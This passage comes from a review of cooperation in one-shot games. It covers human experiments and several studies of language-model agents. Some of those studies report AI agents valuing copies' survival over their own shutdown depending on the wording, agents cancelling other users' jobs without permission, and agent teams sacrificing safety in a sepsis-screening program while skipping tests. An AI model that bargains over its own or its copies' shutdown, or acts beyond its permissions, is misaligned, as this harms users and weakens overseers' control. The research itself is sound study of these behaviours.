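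Evidential reasoning predicts this pattern. By the earlier formula, it favours cooperation in this game whenever the chance of matching moves is above 57 per cent, and students from one university might well expect a chance that high. Caring about the opponent's payoff doesn't explain the drop, since someone who cares should be at least as willing to help a known cooperator. Nor does a tit-for-tat habit, which would lead students to repay cooperation.

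Shafir and Tversky instead thought that people who don't know the other's move often fail to work through what they would do in each case, and so don't notice that they would defect in both. They also suggested that people sometimes act as if their choice could influence the other's, without really believing that it can, which they called quasi-magical thinking. Their figures don't distinguish this from a considered use of evidential decision theory. They don't rule out team reasoning either, because on Bacharach's theory the chance of a double-cross discourages thinking as "we", and learning that the partner has already cooperated makes that chance obvious. The 16 per cent who cooperated even after learning that their partner had done so can't have been reasoning evidentially for their own benefit.

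### Expecting others to do the same

The psychologists Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger explained one-shot cooperation by social projection in *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005). They proposed that a player expects her opponent to make whichever choice she is leaning towards. She therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperation looks better to her even if she has no theory of rational choice.

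This fits a common finding that cooperators expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. But the finding has other explanations. Someone who expects cooperation for unrelated reasons may cooperate because she doesn't want to take advantage of others, and someone who has decided to defect may tell the experimenter that everyone else will too, as an excuse. A better test is to vary how alike the players seem and see whether their choices change. The experiments with cards and with language models described below include such tests.

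### Discussion and group membership

Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell tested whether people cooperate for the sake of a group, even one formed only minutes earlier. *Anomalies: Cooperation* (Dawes and Thaler, 1988) summarises the experiments. The researchers randomly divided fourteen strangers into two groups of seven and gave each person $6. Each could keep the money or give it to a group, whose members would share twice the amount. Depending on the session, gifts went to the giver's own group or to the other one. Only some groups could talk before deciding.

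Without discussion, about 30 per cent of people gave their money away. With discussion, about 70 per cent gave if the money went to their own group, but usually fewer than 30 per cent gave if it went to the other group. People in those sessions had been sitting with members of the other group about ten minutes earlier, yet they often remarked that the best result would be for their own group to keep its money while the other group gave.

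The researchers concluded that discussion created a group identity, because a simple reminder to be generous should have helped both groups. But evidential reasoning also predicts the difference between the groups. A player may be able to infer more from her own decision about people she has just talked to than about people she hasn't, and her earnings depend on the people she talked to only when gifts stay within the group.

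Discussion also lets people make promises. In these experiments, promises went with higher cooperation only in groups where every member had promised. This fits Sugden's view that team reasoners need assurance about one another, but it could also be explained by concern for reputation, since players who break a deal risk never being trusted again (Petersson 2016, *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*). Anonymous choices weaken the reputation explanation, though people may keep promises out of habit even when nobody can check.

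### Picking the same card

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying games without conflict, in which generosity makes no difference. Hi-Lo is too easy, because nearly everyone chooses high. In a harder version, two players each see three cards worth 10 and one worth 9, shuffled separately for each player. Each player's four cards have different patterns on their hidden sides, and the players earn the number on the front only if they pick cards with the same pattern. If both pick a 10, they have a one in three chance of matching, so each earns about 3.3 on average. If both pick the 9, each gets 9 for certain, so a team reasoner picks the 9.

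In cognitive hierarchy theory, the main rival explanation, each player thinks one step further than she expects the other to. In its simplest version, a player who assumes the other picks at random expects an average of 2.5 from choosing a 10 and 2.25 from choosing the 9, so she picks a 10. Someone who expects to meet that kind of player also picks a 10, and so on.

Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) ran games of this kind in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Karpus and Gold report that the Amsterdam choices mostly fitted team reasoning, while the Nottingham choices mostly fitted cognitive hierarchy theory. The participants had also done verbal tasks, in which they had to pick the odd one out in Amsterdam but had more scope to pick favourites in Nottingham. The researchers suspected that these tasks had influenced their number choices. If so, many who picked the 9 may only have been looking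 for the odd one out.

Marco Faillo and colleagues (2013) used games in which two players try to pick the same slice of a pie. Two of the three slices had mirrored payoffs, such as 9 and 10 or 10 and 9, so only the third was easy to single out. Team reasoning predicted the most common choice in 7 of 11 games. Cognitive hierarchy theory could explain the results in the other 4, as well as in 3 of the 7 that team reasoning predicted. Players tended to avoid the third slice when it paid both of them less than the other slices and wasn't more equal. In those games, they may not have thought of themselves as a team, or they may have done so but overlooked the chance of choosing different slices. Karpus and Gold point out that any such test depends on guessing correctly both when people will reason as a team and what the team will aim for.

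In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) tried to change how strongly players identified with each other in an online experiment with 632 students. Half the students read a passage full of words such as "we" and "our" and counted the pronouns. Their partners shared their nationality and political preference, and a single roll of a die could triple both partners' winnings. The other half read a passage with "they" and "their", learned nothing about their partners, and had separate rolls. Everyone then made ten choices between cards and rated their closeness to their partner by choosing among pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap.

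The treatment failed to make people feel clearly closer to their partner. Average closeness was 3.28 in the "we" condition and 3.12 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The "we" group also made slightly fewer choices that fitted team reasoning (4.82 against 4.94 out of ten). Across both conditions, people who felt closer to their partner tended to make more such choices, but the correlation was only 0.18, so differences in closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in choices.

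The treatment led people to rate their partners as more similar to themselves, so it could test social projection, but their choices didn't change. The correlation between closeness and team reasoning fell only from 0.18 to 0.13 when the researchers controlled for perceived similarity. Thom and colleagues concluded that social projection can't be the whole explanation. However, the increase in perceived similarity was small (3.34 against 3.14), and similar nationality or politics may be a poor guide to how someone picks cards.

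In a second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory, each as one of a pair of friends, and played twenty card games either with their friend or with a stranger. The friends felt much closer than the strangers did (4.53 against 2.20), yet they didn't make significantly more choices that fitted team reasoning. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the players by their whole pattern of choices:

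| Pattern of choices | Playing with a stranger (110 people) | Playing with a friend (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Team reasoning | 46.4% | 20.6% |
| Picking the highest number | 40.0% | 58.8% |
| Picking the lowest number or the odd one out | 13.6% | 20.6% |

Strangers who felt closer to their partners made more team-reasoning choices (a correlation of 0.25), but among friends there was almost no such link. Friends' choices instead followed what they expected their partners to do. These expectations weren't accurate, and friends matched on an average of 4.6 of the twenty cards, no better than the strangers' 5.2. The researchers suggest that friends tried to use what they knew about each other, while some strangers, who knew less about their partners, considered what the pair should do.

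The 46.4 and 20.6 per cent figures come from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing their main predictions fail. The strangers sorted into the team-reasoning group also didn't feel significantly closer to their partners than other strangers did. And people who picked the 9 may not have been using team reasoning, because a superrational player would also pick it as the best choice for two people who are sure to follow the same rule.

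### Habits from life and from training text

People who cooperate in a laboratory may be following a habit that usually serves them well outside it, where they often meet the same people again. One way to look for such a habit is to compare players who keep the same partner with players whose partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports human data in which players cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with fixed partners but only 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones, so they clearly noticed whether they would meet again. The cooperation that remained with shuffled partners could still be habit, but the comparison can't distinguish habit from the other motives in the table of predictions.

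Most of the language models in the same study didn't respond as people did. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, the largest drop of any model, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. A model has no history of repeated meetings, but it was trained on a great deal of text about cooperation and on whatever its developer rewarded. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which included a ten-round dilemma, found that cooperation differs between companies' models and between generations of models. Such differences would be unsurprising if cooperation is partly a habit from training.

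### Language models that learn how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested the effect of similarity much more directly than the human experiments did. Nine language models played a one-shot dilemma that gave 3 points to a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator. The researchers asked each model to maximise its own points and told it how similarly the other agent reasoned, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. They collected ten answers from each model at each of eleven similarity levels.

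When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the similarity score rose, from never at 0 per cent to always by some point between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score because it treated the other agent's move as fixed, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, in seven answers out of ten, but went back to defecting at higher scores.

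By the earlier formula, an evidential reasoner should cooperate in this game if the chance of a match is above 75 per cent. Models that worked through the numbers most often assumed instead that the other agent would make the same choice with the stated probability and would otherwise defect. If that probability is *x*, cooperating is worth 2*x* and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when *x* is above 50 per cent. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation, which lowers this threshold, three of the models already cooperated almost every time at scores between 10 and 30 per cent.

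The models' written reasoning also supports the evidential account. The models regularly mentioned their own payoff but rarely the good of both players, and superrational arguments became more common as the score rose. The paper also cites a workshop study by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), in which models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation in that study depended on whether a model expected shared reasoning, not on whether the two players were the same model.

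But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high similarity scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, though at a score of 100 per cent DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Matching die rolls are no evidence that two agents will make the same choice in a dilemma, so the word "similar" may be partly a cue to cooperate for the models that responded to these scores. The models were also probably trained on the arguments for superrationality and may be repeating them. A stricter test would state in the prompt that the other agent has already cooperated. A model that reasons evidentially to maximise only its own points should then defect, however high the score.

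Real similarity may matter as well as reported similarity. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in all 276 possible ways and found more cooperation between models with more similar internal representations. The games lasted five rounds, though, so similar models may have cooperated more because they could predict each other, rather than because they were more willing to cooperate.

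### A "continuation" and a "fork"

An AI agent can also meet an instance that has its own memories. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied how three models treat such an instance in a simulated economy. Each instance pays 10 credits a round to keep running, and shuts down for good if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between packages of work that pay different amounts to itself and to another instance. In the basic version, the other instance never learns of the decision and doesn't face the same question, so the model's choice isn't evidence that the other instance will choose the same way. If the model gives up credits, it must have another reason, such as caring about the other instance or expecting it to serve the same goals.

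The prompt called the other instance either the model's "continuation" or its "fork", but otherwise described it identically, as a duplicate of everything in the model's context up to that point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for either one as highly as a credit for itself. When one instance would have to shut down, however, the model usually accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would. It also usually accepted its continuation's shutdown in return for 100 extra credits for itself. With a continuation, it behaved as if only total credits mattered, as would be expected if it identified with the other instance's outcomes.

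The researchers then told GPT-5.6 Sol that future partners would see its decisions. It became more generous with credits and with its preferred kinds of task, so reputation mattered too. In another version, the prompt described an evaluation that was repeated many times and scored each model by the average number of credits it obtained. Helping its copies would be a good policy under that rule, but GPT-5.6 Sol became more selfish. Its cooperation with copies therefore doesn't seem to have come from being able to predict them. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved in broadly the same way.

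Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, whether or not the other instance was a copy. It valued others' credits as highly as its own and accepted shutdown to keep others running. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable more readily let shut down. Fable favoured its own copies only in the version with repeated evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable both sacrificed themselves for a continuation, but this doesn't show that they did it for the same reason, because Fable would have done it for almost anyone.

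Perrault and Wilder warn that a change of wording can greatly alter current models' behaviour, so these results may not carry over to other settings. The credits were fictional, and some models' reasoning included remarks that the situation looked artificial. Such remarks appeared in 19 per cent of GLM 5.3's answers in the basic version. The difference between "continuation" and "fork" may also reflect how people use the two words in the models' training text.

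### Teams made from one model

Thinking alike can be a handicap when a task needs agents to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete, and their success depended on how they spread their requests. Groups of OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. This rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group saw a different number in its prompt, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. The total number of requests for the main option was nearly the same in both cases, but different numbers divided those requests better within each group. Like the players in Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, the agents needed something to make their choices differ.

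Agents may also fail together when they share both a model and a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

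The teams gave up more than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models.

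Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer failures. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they did find. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task much less clearly.

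The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. Reviewing each other's work and talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. This result is some evidence against the idea that shared weights make several agents one, because each programmer treated its own part of the work as the limit of its job. But the agents had no conflicting payoffs, so the experiment didn't test whether they would betray each other. They also had different assignments, and developers often want agents to stay within their assignments. The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged which behaviours had occurred.

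*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to testing merging. It compares one agent serving several users with a team in which each user has a separate agent, using up to five models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent if they could send messages and 7 per cent if they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

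Some agents were selfish or overbearing. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, though Opus 5 never did. A more common problem was that agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Direct messages didn't always help. In a clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0 per cent of cases without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them.

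The coordinator received every user's request in one place, so its advantage over the team may come from pooling information as much as from merging choices. The tasks also involved many steps, so they only loosely resemble a one-shot dilemma.

Further tests suggest that separate agents can often do as well as a single one if they have the right instructions. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents with stricter rules about same-day bookings and about acting on what they heard succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for a coordinator without those rules. In another setting, four users' agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Coordinators achieved 92 to 93 per cent of the best possible value, and teams about 80 per cent. When every agent had the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams reached about 97 per cent without a leader, though each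 agent still worked for its own user.
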